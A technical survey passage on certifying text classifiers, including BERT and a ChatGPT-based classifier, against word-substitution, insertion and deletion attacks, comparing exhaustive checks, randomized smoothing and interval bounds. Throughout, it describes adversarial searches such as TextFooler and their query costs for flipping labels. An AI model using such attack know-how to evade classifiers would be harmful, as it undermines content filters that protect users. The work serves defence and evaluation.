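For text, a known limit on how much the score can change could also replace queries. If the tester in the four-word example knew that no single replacement could lower the score by more than 4, the original score of 5 would prove d* ≥ 2 without any altered texts. But the tester can't learn this limit from queries without trying the relevant combinations. Replacing D lowers the score by 1 in the original text but by 4 once C has changed, and the tester can't infer this difference from the level 1 results.

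Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, obtain such a limit from the network itself. They train convolutional classifiers so that each edit (an insertion, deletion or replacement) can change the output only by a limited amount. One pass through the network then gives a number of edits that are certified not to change the classification. On AG News, 38.8 percent of texts were both correctly classified and certified against one edit, and 13.9 percent against two. They report that the method is four orders of magnitude faster than existing ones, whose computing demands they call prohibitive. However, it requires a specially trained classifier, so it doesn't help someone testing an existing one from outside.

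Sun and Ruan's formula overstates the size of a level by a factor of p!, but the bounds are still valid because repeating a query doesn't make them wrong. However, a program that followed the formula literally would send every pair twice and every triple six times.

### The midpoint as an estimate

At any time, both tools can report a single estimate from the bounds L and U, which is (L + U)/2 with a possible error of (U − L)/2. For Sun and Ruan's Yelp review, the recorded bounds after level 1 were 1 and 9, so the estimate was 5, give or take 4. The true value was 3.

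The midpoint has the smallest worst-case error of any single guess. Sun and Ruan call it a "sample mean", although it involves no sampling, and d* has no particular tendency to lie midway between the bounds. For the digit image with bounds of 1 and 27, the midpoint was 14 and the true value was 3. The estimate was too high because the greedy search had found a poor upper bound.

This makes midpoints risky for comparing classifiers. Ruan and colleagues ran only the first stage of L0-TRE on five well-known image networks, using a single photograph. They call VGG-16 the most robust, with a value of 15, and AlexNet the least, with 2. AlexNet's value is exact, but for VGG-16 a clear first stage proves only that d* is at least 2, so its smallest flip could be the same size as AlexNet's. VGG-16's value of 15 may reflect either a robust network or an unsuccessful search.

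An average over many texts or images is less sensitive to a single bad search, as the 1.97 and 2.1 for the digits suggest, though there the estimate was slightly too low instead. This may be partly because the tool records a safe radius as the lower bound, which lowers the midpoint by half a pixel for every image that hasn't converged. Averaging also won't remove the difference if the searches do consistently worse on one classifier than on another. A tester can avoid these problems by reporting both bounds and calling one classifier more robust only when its lower bound is above the other's upper bound.

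### How quickly the bounds met on real texts

Sun and Ruan tested three classifiers (BERT, a convolutional network and a recurrent network called an LSTM) on four collections of texts. They limited text length and the number of synonyms because long texts with many candidate synonyms slow convergence. The table lists these limits, the average upper bound for BERT after level 1, and the best result from six other search methods.

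| Texts | Length limit | Synonyms per word | TextVerifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short movie reviews) | 100 words | 50 | 1.57 | 2.23 (BERT-Attack) |
| IMDB | 50 words | 20 | 4.50 | 4.87 (PSO) |
| Yelp | 50 words | 20 | 4.12 | 6.10 (BERT-Attack) |
| AG News | 50 words | 20 | 3.67 | 5.96 (genetic) |

Cutting texts to 50 words matters most for the IMDB reviews, which average 215 words. A bound for the first 50 words of a review may not hold for the full review, which may have a higher or lower d*. Sun and Ruan say their tool can still process long texts, but with a larger gap between the bounds.

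The convergence test used 1,000 texts, of which BERT classified almost 900 correctly. For more than 850 of these, the bounds had met by the end of level 2. This high rate depends as much on the classifier and the synonym lists as on the method. The tool stops when it finds a flip at the current level, so for these texts one or two replacements were enough to change the label. About 95 percent of the correctly classified texts therefore had a d* of 1 or 2.

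Yang and colleagues, who also tried every change, found far fewer such texts. With five substitutes per word, one or two replacements flipped BERT's label on 40 percent of short movie reviews and 26 percent of IMDB reviews. Sun and Ruan's longer synonym lists probably account for much of the difference, since each added word is another chance of a flip. Longer lists also make each level larger, so if Sun and Ruan's classifier had been robust to them, their tool would have had to check one level after another in full, and few of the texts would have converged.

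Flips are harder to find in full-length IMDB reviews. With BERT, Yang and colleagues cleared the first three levels for 61.5 percent of the reviews, which gives L = 4. They left out level 4 because it took too long. In a separate sample of 1,000 reviews, their search found a flip for 89.9 percent, changing 4.5 words on average. If the two samples are alike, roughly half of all the reviews have a lower bound of 4 and a finite upper bound. For these, the tester knows that three replacements can't cause a flip and that some larger number can.

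Even when the bounds don't meet, clearing levels makes it possible to compare classifiers without relying on the quality of a search. On short movie reviews, a single replacement flipped 36 percent of a recurrent network's labels and 20 percent of BERT's. On SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another, one replacement in the second sentence flipped more of BERT's labels (71 percent) than the recurrent network's (57 percent). These figures cover every permitted change, so the differences can't come from a search that suited one network better.

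### Comparing the upper bounds with other methods

TextVerifier's upper bounds are lower on average than those of all six methods it was compared with, for every classifier and collection. The difference is sometimes very small. For the LSTM on Yelp reviews, the averages are 3.58 for TextVerifier and 3.60 for the closest other method. But the methods did not search the same substitution set. Sun and Ruan ran the other six in TextAttack, a library of attack methods, with different sources of replacements. BERT-Attack takes its candidates from a BERT language model, PSO uses a dictionary of units of meaning, and TextBugger changes characters within words.

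Since d* depends on the substitution set, an upper bound from one set is not an upper bound for another. A method with a stricter list will need more replacements, however well it searches. The averages also cover only the texts on which each method succeeded, which can make a weaker search look better than it is, and the comparison gives no success rates.

There is still good reason to expect low upper bounds from TextVerifier. It tries every one-word replacement before combining any, so it never misses one that flips the prediction, and it ranks words by their best substitute instead of by the effect of deleting them. Finding out how much of its advantage comes from how it searches and how much from the word lists would require testing all methods with the same lists.

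Yang and colleagues tested their own search this way, giving it, TextFooler and a particle-swarm method the same five candidates per word. On IMDB reviews with BERT, their search changed 2.9 percent of the words on average, against 4.3 percent for the particle swarm and 8.5 percent for TextFooler. It found a strictly smaller flip than both rivals on 498 of the 1,000 reviews, and neither rival found a smaller one on any of them. On short movie reviews it was strictly better on only 30 of 956 texts. A search has fewer ways to go wrong on a short text, so most of the methods' flips there may already have been as small as possible.

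Sun and Ruan also compare speed, but they measure running time on their own graphics card and do not report how many texts each method sent to the classifier. They left out the genetic method and PSO as too slow. Their tool gains much of its speed by processing many texts in parallel, which helps someone who has a copy of the classifier but does not reduce the number of texts. With 10 editable words and 50 synonyms for each, the tool queries 500 texts before it tries its first combination, while a greedy search may flip the label after trying the synonyms of one or two words.

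In the image paper, Ruan and colleagues say that a single query of the network is enough for the main computation at each stage, but by "query" they mean a batch of inputs. For 20 digit images of 28 by 28 pixels and four values per pixel, the first batch contains 62,720 altered images. A tester who pays an online service for each text would have to count every input in a batch as a separate query.

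## Certifying a randomized version of the classifier

Randomized smoothing avoids the exhaustive check by certifying a smoothed classifier, which runs the original classifier (the "base classifier") on many random alterations of the text and returns the most common answer. A single odd answer that could decide the result of an exhaustive check counts as only one vote among many.

An attacker who replaces a few words affects only part of the mix of random alterations. If 95 percent of the votes go to "negative" and the attack can affect at most 40 percent of the mix, "negative" keeps at least 55 percent. The tester therefore needs queries only to measure the vote on the original text, and can calculate the largest possible change in the mix without querying any attacked texts.

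For the review with 10 editable words and 5 substitutes for each, checking every change of up to five words takes 934,925 queries. SAFER, Ye and colleagues' method, takes 5,000, and this number doesn't grow with the number of words or substitutes. It gives a lower bound on d* for the smoothed classifier, with a small probability of error.

### Random synonyms

SAFER replaces each word in a text with a random draw from that word's perturbation set, a set of similar words. This set is separate from the list of substitutes the attacker may use.

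Suppose each perturbation set has 10 words, and the sets for "good" and "fine" have nine words in common. If an attacker replaces "good" with "fine", nine of the ten possible draws at that position are the same as before and just as likely, so the overlap is 0.9. If the attacker replaces R words, each with an overlap of 0.9, the draws at all R positions come from the shared words with probability 0.9^R. In those cases, the base classifier receives the same texts as often as before the attack and gives the same answers.

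Nothing limits the answers in the rest of the mix. In the worst case, the leading class loses a share of 1 − 0.9^R and the runner-up gains as much. Write g for the gap between their vote shares on the original text and o for the overlap. The label is safe if

g > 2(1 − o^R).

If the vote is 95 to 5 percent, then g = 0.9. With five replacements, 59 percent of the mix stays the same and each share can move by at most 41 points, so the leader keeps at least 54 percent. With six, each share can move by almost 47 points, and the leader could drop to 48 percent. The bound therefore certifies five replacements but not six, so the safe radius of the smoothed classifier is at least 5, and L = 6. Solving the condition for R gives the certified radius directly as the largest whole number below ln(1 − g/2) / ln o, which is 5.67 here.

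In real texts, the overlap differs from word to word. For each word, Ye and colleagues take the smallest overlap with any permitted substitute. They then multiply the R smallest of these values, which accounts for an attacker who picks the most damaging words.

### What more samples can and cannot improve

The tester doesn't know the true vote shares and has to estimate them from N random alterations. Ye and colleagues allow for the error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of random samples can stray from its true value. For c classes and an error probability δ, they subtract

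2 √( ln(c/δ) / 2N )

from the estimated gap. With two classes, 5,000 samples and an error probability of 1 percent, this is 0.046. An estimated gap of 0.9 shrinks to 0.854, which is still above the 0.819 needed for five replacements. With 1,000 samples the deduction is 0.103, and the test certifies only four.

Extra samples stop helping beyond a certain point. Even if the tester knew that the gap was exactly 0.9, the bound would certify five replacements, and a unanimous vote would raise that only to six. The bound is still limited because it assumes the worst case for the part of the mix that changes.

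Ye and colleagues prove that no calculation from the same vote shares can give a better bound. For any vote on the original text, some base classifier produces exactly these shares for the top two classes, and its shares shift by the full amount under attack. A tester who knows only the vote cannot rule out that this is the classifier being tested. The actual base classifier is probably less fragile, so the true d* of the smoothed classifier may be well above L, but showing this would take information beyond the vote.

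### How SAFER certifies whole reviews

In their experiments, Ye and colleagues let the attacker replace every word that has a synonym. With an overlap of 0.9 for each word, even a unanimous vote could not certify seven replacements, and an IMDB review has over 200 words. They still certified 87.35 percent of the reviews as correctly classified under any combination of synonyms, using BERT as the base classifier. For these reviews, d* of the smoothed classifier is infinite, subject to a 1 percent error probability per text.

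This is possible because the method builds perturbation sets from groups of words linked through chains of synonyms. If a group has fewer than K words, every word in it gets the whole group as its perturbation set, so the overlap is exactly 1 and replacing one member with another has no effect on the vote. Only words in larger groups, where each word gets its K nearest neighbours, can weaken the bound. The method therefore works largely by making the smoothed classifier give the same output for all members of a group.

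A larger K makes more words interchangeable but also mixes in less similar words. The table shows the effect on IMDB reviews with a convolutional network as the base classifier.

| K | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate. At K = 1,000 the smoothed classifier is very stable, but it gets a third of the reviews wrong. At K = 100, which Ye and colleagues use elsewhere, the convolutional network's certified accuracy is slightly higher than the 79.7 percent that Jia and colleagues' method reaches by computing ranges inside the network.

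An ordinary BERT classified 91 percent of the IMDB reviews correctly, but only 20.1 percent after an attack with TextFooler, so smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly while making the classifier much more robust. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, the convolutional network's certified accuracy was just 24.9 percent. The 1 percent error probability also applies to each text separately, so up to about a dozen false certificates in a test of 1,250 reviews would be consistent with it.

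### Random masking

SAFER's guarantee requires knowing the attacker's synonym list. Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, drop this requirement. Their method, RanMASK, randomly replaces most of the words with a marker for a missing word and takes a vote over many such copies. The attacker may put anything in the changed positions, including misspelled words.

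Suppose a text has n words and each copy keeps k of them. If the attacker has changed d words and a copy hides all of them, it is identical to a copy of the original text. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the words to keep, and C(n − d, k) of these avoid every changed word. The share of copies that the attack can affect is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k),

and no class can gain or lose more than this. With two classes, the label is safe if the leader's share minus Δ is above one half.

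Suppose a text has 50 words, each copy keeps 5 of them, and all N copies in the tester's sample get the same label. The true share of that label, p, could still be slightly below 100 percent. The probability that all N copies get that label is p^N, so for an error probability of 0.001, the lower confidence limit on p is 0.001^(1/N). When some copies get a different label, the Clopper–Pearson method, which Zeng and colleagues use, extends this calculation. The table shows how many copies, all with the same label, are needed to certify d changes.

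| Changed words d | Share of copies affected | Unanimous samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 14 |
| 2 | 19.2% | 19 |
| 3 | 27.6% | 28 |
| 4 | 35.3% | 44 |
| 5 | 42.3% | 87 |
| 6 | 48.7% | 547 |
| 7 | 54.6% | impossible |

With 30 samples, the tester can certify three word changes, and with 100 samples, it can certify five. Certifying six takes 547 samples because the attack can affect nearly half the copies, so the leading label's share must be almost exactly 100 percent. The six-word certificate covers every text that differs from the original in up to six words, which is more than 10^35 texts for a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

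A simple base classifier shows why seven replacements cannot be certified. Suppose it returns "negative" if it sees the word "awful" and "positive" otherwise. A review without that word gets a unanimous "positive" vote. If an attacker replaces seven of its 50 words with "awful", 54.6 percent of the copies keep at least one of them, and the smoothed classifier switches to "negative". For this classifier d* is exactly 7. A tester who samples only copies of the original would get the same unanimous vote from a classifier that ignores "awful", and so cannot tell the two apart with any number of samples.

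The table also assumes that all the answers agree. If one answer in 100 differs, the confidence limit falls from 0.933 to 0.911 and the certified number falls from five to four.

Keeping fewer words raises the maximum number of changes the bound can certify. The maximum is three when the tester keeps 10 of the 50 words and 24 when the tester keeps only one, but then the base classifier has to recognize the category from a single word.

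A tester can also save queries by checking the results partway, provided the allowed error probability covers both checks. In the example, with an error probability of 0.0005 for each check, the tester can still certify five changes after 100 unanimous samples. The tester can stop there or continue to 601 samples to try to certify a sixth.

### A shortcut in the masking bound

Zeng and colleagues use a less strict test than the one above. An attack can take votes from the leader only on copies that originally voted for the leader, so the leader loses at most βΔ, where β is the leader's share among the copies that keep at least one changed word. This bound is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues estimated β for randomly chosen positions, found that it was very close to the leader's overall share, and used that share instead.

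An attacker chooses positions deliberately, not at random. Suppose a 50-word review has five strongly positive words, and each copy again keeps five words. The classifier labels every copy with at least one of those positive words "positive", along with 83 percent of the other copies, for a total of 90 percent. If the attacker replaces the five words with strongly negative ones, the classifier labels every copy that keeps any of them "negative". The "positive" share falls to 47.7 percent, and the label flips. With β set to 0.9, the test gives 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.423 = 0.519 and wrongly certifies five changes. With β set to 1, which is always safe, it certifies four.

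The published radii may also be too high by one for another reason. The pseudocode raises the number of changes until the test fails, then returns the number at which it failed. That number is L, not the safe radius, which is the reverse of the error in Sun and Ruan's tool. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) ran RanMASK on the same news collection and got median radii of 2, 4 and 4 for masking rates of 80, 90 and 95 percent, each one lower than the 3, 5 and 5 that Zeng and colleagues report. Differences in training or in β could also explain the gap.

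The reported results still depend heavily on the task. Zeng and colleagues used RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, with 5,000 samples per text and an error probability of 5 percent. On AG News, raising the masking rate from 40 to 90 percent of the words increased the reported median radius from 1 to 5 words and lowered accuracy from 96.2 to 91.1 percent. On SST2, a collection of single sentences from movie reviews, the median never exceeded 2, and reaching 2 lowered accuracy by about 10 points. At 90 percent masking, accuracy on SST2 was 49.6 percent, no better than guessing. Many words in a news story point to its topic, but a sentence about a film may express its sentiment in one or two words, which the masks usually hide.

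### Weighted sampling

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) presents WordDP, a method that bases its guarantee on differential privacy, a framework for protecting personal data. Differential privacy limits how much a change to one record in a database can alter the probabilities of a computation's results. WordDP treats the text as the database and its words as the records. If no permitted attack can change any average class score by more than a factor of e^ε, then no such attack can change the label when the highest average score is more than e^(2ε) times the second highest. For ε = 0.5, the highest score must be more than about 2.7 times the second highest.

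In its exact form, the method draws texts from the substitution set, favouring those with scores close to the original's. Computing the sampling probabilities requires querying every text in the set, which smoothing is meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues therefore draw N texts uniformly, weight each one's scores by how close they are to the original's, and add up the weighted scores. This takes N + 1 queries with score access.

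The shortcut leaves out a constant that would make the weights add up to 1, because computing it would require the full set. This doesn't affect the test, which only compares classes with each other, since the constant would multiply every class's score equally. However, a weighted score can exceed 1, and the usual confidence limits for scores between 0 and 1 are then too narrow.

A more serious problem is that the factor e^ε can hold only if the original and the attacked text have the same candidates. They do when the attacker may replace every editable word and all words in a synonym group share one list. But suppose the attacker may replace at most three words, and the smoothed classifier draws from all texts within three replacements of its input. Some candidates for the attacked text are then up to six replacements away from the original. The classifier could never draw them from the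 original, so their probability there is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor cannot give the positive probability they have under the attacked text. The argument is therefore sound when every editable word may change. With a smaller limit, it holds only if the set of candidates stays fixed.

When the set is the same for all its texts, a very small ε makes the draws nearly uniform and the vote nearly identical for every text in the set. An overlap of 1 has the same effect in SAFER. Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier defences and classification more than 30 times as fast as the best previous certified method. They attribute SAFER's slowness to computing overlaps between synonym sets, which takes no queries, so the speed-up doesn't mean 30 times fewer queries.

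### Insertions, deletions and new word orders

The guarantees so far cover only word replacements, so they don't apply when an attacker inserts an extra word. Masking doesn't help, because every masked copy is still one position longer than the original text. CERT-ED instead deletes words at random and closes the gaps. If it deletes all the inserted words, the result could also have come from the original text.

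For replacements, a copy is unaffected if the random deletion removes all r changed words, which happens with probability p^r when each word is deleted with probability p. The condition is therefore the same as SAFER's, with p in place of the overlap, so a deletion rate of 0.9 with a gap of 0.9 again certifies five changes. Huang, Marchant and colleagues prove that the same radius holds for any mixture of replacements, insertions and deletions.

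The bound certifies more edits when the attacker can only insert words or only delete them. With the same rate and gap, it certifies six insertions or 21 deletions. It certifies more deletions because the vote on the original text already includes copies without the deleted words. If the runner-up gets 5 percent of all votes and 11 percent of copies lack 21 particular words, the runner-up can get at most 46 percent of the votes from those copies.

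Huang, Marchant and colleagues compared deletion with masking on five text collections, using RoBERTa. They used 1,000 samples to find the leading class and 4,000 to estimate its share. The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts and the median certified radius, at the best of three deletion or masking rates.

| Texts | No smoothing | Masking | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.8% | 93.9%, radius 2 | 93.3%, radius 2 |
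| IMDB | 93.5% | 86.9%, radius 2 | 88.3%, radius 2 |
| Spam emails | 98.0% | 97.7%, radius 6 | 97.8%, radius 6 |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 97.9%, radius 6 | 98.3%, radius 6 |
| Satirical news | 94.2% | 90.1%, radius 7 | 92.1%, radius 8 |

A radius of 2 for deletion covers more texts than a radius of 2 for masking, because it also covers insertions and deletions. SAFER's results on IMDB look better than a radius of 2, but they cover only synonym substitutions. Here the attacker may use any words, and two well-placed ones can reverse what a review says, so a low radius may simply reflect a change in meaning.

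In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) use a different form of randomness for each type of change, covering synonyms, reordered words, insertions and deletions. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7 percent. But for insertions they add noise to the vectors that represent words inside the network, which someone who can only send text cannot do. Huang, Marchant and colleagues also object that the certificates cover only some of the texts at a given edit distance. They say the radius guaranteed against all edits is zero for any text of more than two words.

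### Smoothing a language model

Since smoothing needs only labels, its base classifier can also be a language model behind a paid service. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, with 1,000 altered texts per input. CluCERT first has a language model rank the words by importance and keeps only the top ones. It leaves a random selection of these unchanged and replaces the rest with synonyms. Then it groups the altered texts by meaning and takes the vote over the largest group, discarding the others.

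Wang and colleagues report that CluCERT's average certified radius is 1.58 words on movie-review sentences and 3.51 on AG News. RanMASK, applied to the same shortened texts, averaged 1.24 and 2.78. Without the grouping step, CluCERT averaged 1.51 and 3.38, so most of its advantage over RanMASK does not come from grouping.

These radii are lower bounds on d* only if the proof holds for the procedure as Wang and colleagues ran it, and the proof has several gaps. The first concerns a "recovery factor" γ, which multiplies Δ and so makes the certified radius larger. The proof defines γ as the highest probability, over all permitted attacks and all choices of kept words, that the answer changes when a changed word is among those kept. It also assumes that the kept words fully determine the altered text, so the probability in each case is either 0 or 1, and γ is 1 if any case changes the answer.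 Ruling that out would require the exhaustive check again. Wang and colleagues instead set γ to the leading answer's estimated share of the vote, assuming that the prediction is roughly independent of whether a copy keeps a changed word. RanMASK uses the same shortcut, and both fail when an attacker picks the words that matter most.

Setting γ to 1 would not be enough to repair the proof. The formula for Δ assumes that a changed word has no influence on a copy that doesn't keep it. This is true of masks, because the same marker replaces either word. But CluCERT substitutes a synonym, and a synonym of the attacker's word may not be a synonym of the original. If an attacker replaces "thoughtful" with "polite", the copies that don't keep "polite" still contain synonyms of it. SAFER accounts for this through the overlap of the two words' synonym sets, but CluCERT's bound has no such term.

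The other two steps cause similar problems. An attack could change which words the language model ranks as important, so replacing one word in the full text might alter several in the shortened one. It could also change which group of altered texts is the largest. Wang and colleagues prove that grouping increases the radius if it raises the leader's share and lowers the others', but their proof covers only the vote on the original text. A valid bound would also have to limit how much grouping can change the vote on an attacked text.

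The radii are therefore estimates of robustness, not certificates. A tester who wants a certificate for a language model can use plain masking with β set to 1, but the radii will be smaller.

CluCERT is about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, an earlier method that has a language model fill in the masked words. It saves time by looking up synonyms instead of generating them. The vote still uses up to 1,000 altered versions of each test text, so certifying the 2,000 test texts in each collection could take up to two million classification queries.

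### Upper bounds for a smoothed classifier

The searches described earlier can also be used to look for a flip in a smoothed classifier, but each smoothed prediction requires a query for every random alteration in the vote. TextFooler's average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review would become 113,400 with 100 alterations per vote, and over a million with 1,000.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues ran into this problem when they attacked their smoothed classifiers, even though they used only 100 samples per vote. They stopped each attack after 10 minutes. One method, Clare, made an average of 8,891 queries per AG News text against CERT-ED. If each of these was a vote, as the set-up suggests, Clare sent almost 900,000 texts to the base classifier for each news text. On the long satirical articles, every Clare attack ran out of time. They counted these attacks as failures, so the reported accuracy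 under attack equals the accuracy without one, which shows only that the search was too slow.

Votes also give an attacker's search less information than scores do. Zeng and colleagues used TextFooler to attack two versions of RanMASK on AG News. When the smoothed classifier averaged the base model's scores, 42.7 percent of the texts survived, compared with 55.1 percent when it counted votes. They found that vote counting can sometimes mislead a greedy search that relies on scores, so some of the higher survival rate may come from a poorly guided search rather than a higher d*.

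One query can prove a flip for the deployed classifier. For a smoothed classifier, the tester has to show that the true share of the original label is below one half, and sampling can show this only with some probability of error. With two classes and an error probability of 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1,400 samples if the observed share is 45 percent, and about 35,000 if it is 49 percent. Close votes are likely for the smallest flips, since a single extra replacement may be enough to change the majority. The tester should also confirm a flip with fresh samples, because a search over thousands of candidates will find some whose votes look like flips by chance.

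The same randomness affects anyone who uses the smoothed classifier, because the certificate covers the vote over all possible alterations, while a user gets a vote over a sample. In the masking example with 100 unanimous samples and five changed words, the leading label is guaranteed only 51 percent of the full vote. If an attack reduced its share to that level, a new vote over 100 copies would return the wrong label about four times in ten.

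### Retraining the base model

The proofs for SAFER, RanMASK and CERT-ED hold for any base classifier, but the good results come from models trained for the purpose. Ye and colleagues train theirs on randomly altered texts, and with BERT they adjust only the top layer. Zeng and colleagues train on masked texts, and Huang, Marchant and colleagues train on texts with deleted words. A classifier trained only on complete reviews may do badly when nine words out of ten are missing.

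A tester with query access cannot retrain the model and has to accept whatever vote it gives. Even with unlimited samples, a vote of 70 to 30 certifies only two replacements, whether the overlap is 0.9 or, as in the example, 5 of 50 words are kept. Random synonyms are probably the better choice for an unmodified classifier, because the altered texts still look like ordinary writing. The operator of a service could add the vote without retraining, but would then have to run the classifier hundreds of times for each text submitted.

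## What access to the model's internals adds

A tester who has the weights can calculate lower bounds that would take far too many queries to establish by testing one text at a time. Jia and colleagues ran such a calculation on 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5 seconds, and each certificate covers every combination of permitted replacements. A genetic search for replacements that flip the label took over three hours on the same reviews and could give only upper bounds.

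The main argument for using the weights is that a calculation through the layers, unlike smoothing, applies to the deployed classifier itself, and its running time depends mainly on the size of the network rather than the number of possible texts.

### Ranges in place of texts

The most common calculation is interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of possible values layer by layer from the network's input to its output.

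As an example, take a text with two editable words and a network that represents each word as a single number. (Real networks use hundreds of numbers per word.) The first word has the value a = 3, and its substitutes have the values 2 and 1. The second has the value b = 1, and its only substitute has the value 2. One layer computes

h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a − b),

and the score is h₁ − h₂. The label is "positive" if the score is at least 1. The original text scores 4 − 2 = 2. The calculation then goes as follows:

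1. The inputs range from 1 to 3 for a and from 1 to 2 for b.
2. The lowest a + b uses the lowest value of each, which gives 2. The highest is 5.
3. The lowest a − b uses the lowest a and the highest b, which gives −1. The highest is 2.
4. Taking the maximum with 0 never reverses the order of two numbers, so it is enough to apply it to the ends of each range. This puts h₁ between 2 and 5, and h₂ between 0 and 2.
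5. The lowest score uses the lowest h₁ and the highest h₂, which gives 0. The highest score is 5.

Since 0 is below 1, the calculation cannot certify the text. But the text is safe, because all six of its versions, including the original, score between 2 and 4. The calculated range is too wide because step 5 combines the lowest h₁, which requires a = 1, with the highest h₂, which requires a = 3, and no text has both values of a.

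Splitting the substitution set can recover some of the lost precision. The calculation gives a lowest score of 1 when a is limited to 3 or 2, and a lowest score of 2 when a is 1. Both parts pass, so two calculations certify all six texts. Splitting until each part held a single text would mean checking every text again.

The calculated ranges get looser with depth. Suppose a layer turns two numbers, u and v, into u + v and u − v, and the next layer does the same with the results. The outputs are 2u and 2v. If u and v can each vary by 1, the outputs can vary by only 2, but the calculated ranges have a width of 4, twice the true width. Each further pair of layers doubles this factor, so after 12 layers the ranges are 64 times too wide. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, all more complicated than these. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022)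 gives no interval result for BERT, on the grounds that the bounds grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use.

### How many passes the calculation saves

Jia and colleagues let every word change at once. For each number in a word's representation, they take the lowest and highest values among the word and its substitutes. If the calculation produces a certificate, d* is infinite for that substitution set. Otherwise, L stays at 1.

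Huang and colleagues instead limit the number of substitutions to δ, so a certificate gives L = δ + 1. They send every text with a single substitution through the first layer, record how much each value changes, and multiply the largest decrease and the largest increase by δ. Suppose a value is 4 for the original text, and single substitutions change it by −2, −1 and +1. For δ = 3, the range runs from 4 − 6 = −2 to 4 + 3 = 7. The effects of several substitutions add up before the activation function, so three of them can't exceed three times the largest. But the range also allows for making the worst substitution three times, which is impossible in a real text. From the second layer on, they use ordinary intervals.

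After the first layer, this takes two passes through the network for any δ, one for the lower ends of the ranges and one for the upper ends. Huang and colleagues compare this with checking every text. The table gives the number of passes for the text with the most variants in each collection. SST is the collection of movie-review sentences from which SST2 comes.

| Texts and type of change | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | Intervals |
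|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, synonyms | 49 | 674 | 5,136 | 2 |
| SST, typing errors | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 | 2 |
| AG News, typing errors | 722 | 260,282 | not feasible | 2 |

For three changes, the largest saving is a factor of about 2,600 for synonyms and 700,000 for typing errors. For one change, the saving is much smaller, especially since the two passes do not include the first-layer work on each single substitution.

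That takes little work here because Huang and colleagues allow only typing errors that hit a neighbouring key. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted the method to insertions, deletions and replacements of any character, so a text can have up to 85,686 single-edit variants. In one of their tests on AG News, the interval method took 31.5 seconds per text and certified 29.1 percent of the texts. Checking every variant took 29.1 seconds per text and showed that 62.1 percent were safe, so the interval method saved no time and certified fewer than half of the safe texts.

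Huang and colleagues also found the bounds very loose for networks they had not trained for the purpose. They suggest substitutes may lie too far apart in embedding space, which makes the ranges wide from the start. Using word vectors that place synonyms closer together increased the share of certified texts by up to 33.2 percent for an ordinarily trained network.

Their main remedy is to add a penalty to the usual training objective for the worst case that the network's ranges permit, in which the correct class has its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. The table shows the results on SST sentences with up to three typing errors. HotFlip is a search that uses the network's gradients to choose its changes.

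| Training | Unaltered sentences | After HotFlip | After checking every change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| On texts altered by HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| On the ranges | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

In the second row, HotFlip left about three quarters of the sentences correctly classified. Most of these sentences have a label-flipping change that HotFlip missed, even though it could use the model's weights.

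### Special training on longer reviews

Jia and colleagues got similar results on full IMDB reviews, which have too many permitted variants to check them all. They bounded the share of reviews that a convolutional network classifies correctly under all permitted changes, using the genetic search for the upper bound and the intervals for the lower bound.

| Training | Upper bound (search) | Lower bound (intervals) |
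|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| On the ranges | 75.0% | 74.2% |

With training on the ranges, only 0.8 percent of the reviews remain undecided. The ordinary network's lower bound is only 0.1 percent, but the ranges can have missed at most 7.8 percent of the reviews, because the network got all the others wrong either before or after the search. About 35 percent of the second network's reviews survived the search but were not certified, and Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the search was too weak or the ranges too wide.

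The special training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89 to 81 percent and took two to four times as long per round. It also relied on an extra layer that adjusts the word vectors before the calculation sets ranges around them. Without this layer, the certified share never exceeded 52.2 percent on the development reviews.

The training also changed the kind of flips that remained. The genetic search either flipped the specially trained network's label by changing a couple of words or found no flip at all, which suggests that d* is usually either very small or infinite. Most of these flips were on reviews where the network had been unsure. It had been more than 70 percent confident on only 14 percent of the flipped reviews. The ordinary network had been that confident on 92 percent of its flipped reviews, so high confidence is poor evidence of robustness in an ordinary network.

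The method also works for recurrent networks and for attention, which lets a network weigh words against each other. Jia and colleagues worked out the rules for both. For example, the smallest and largest possible values of a product of two uncertain numbers are among the four products of the end points of their ranges. With training on the ranges, they certified 63.0 percent of IMDB reviews for an LSTM and 72.4 percent of SNLI examples for a small attention network.

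### Distances in embedding space

Linear relaxation bounds each value above and below by linear functions of the inputs, whereas intervals use fixed numbers. It therefore keeps some of the information that intervals lose about which values depend on the same word.

In the two-word example, a + b is always positive, so h₁ is exactly a + b. For h₂, the difference a − b lies between −1 and 2. Over that range, max(0, a − b) never rises above the straight line ⅔(a − b + 1). The score is therefore at least

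a + b − ⅔(a − b + 1) = ⅓a + 5⁄3 b − ⅔.

This is lowest when a and b are both 1, where it equals 4⁄3. That is above 1, so linear relaxation certifies the text without any splitting. The true minimum is 2, and the intervals gave 0.

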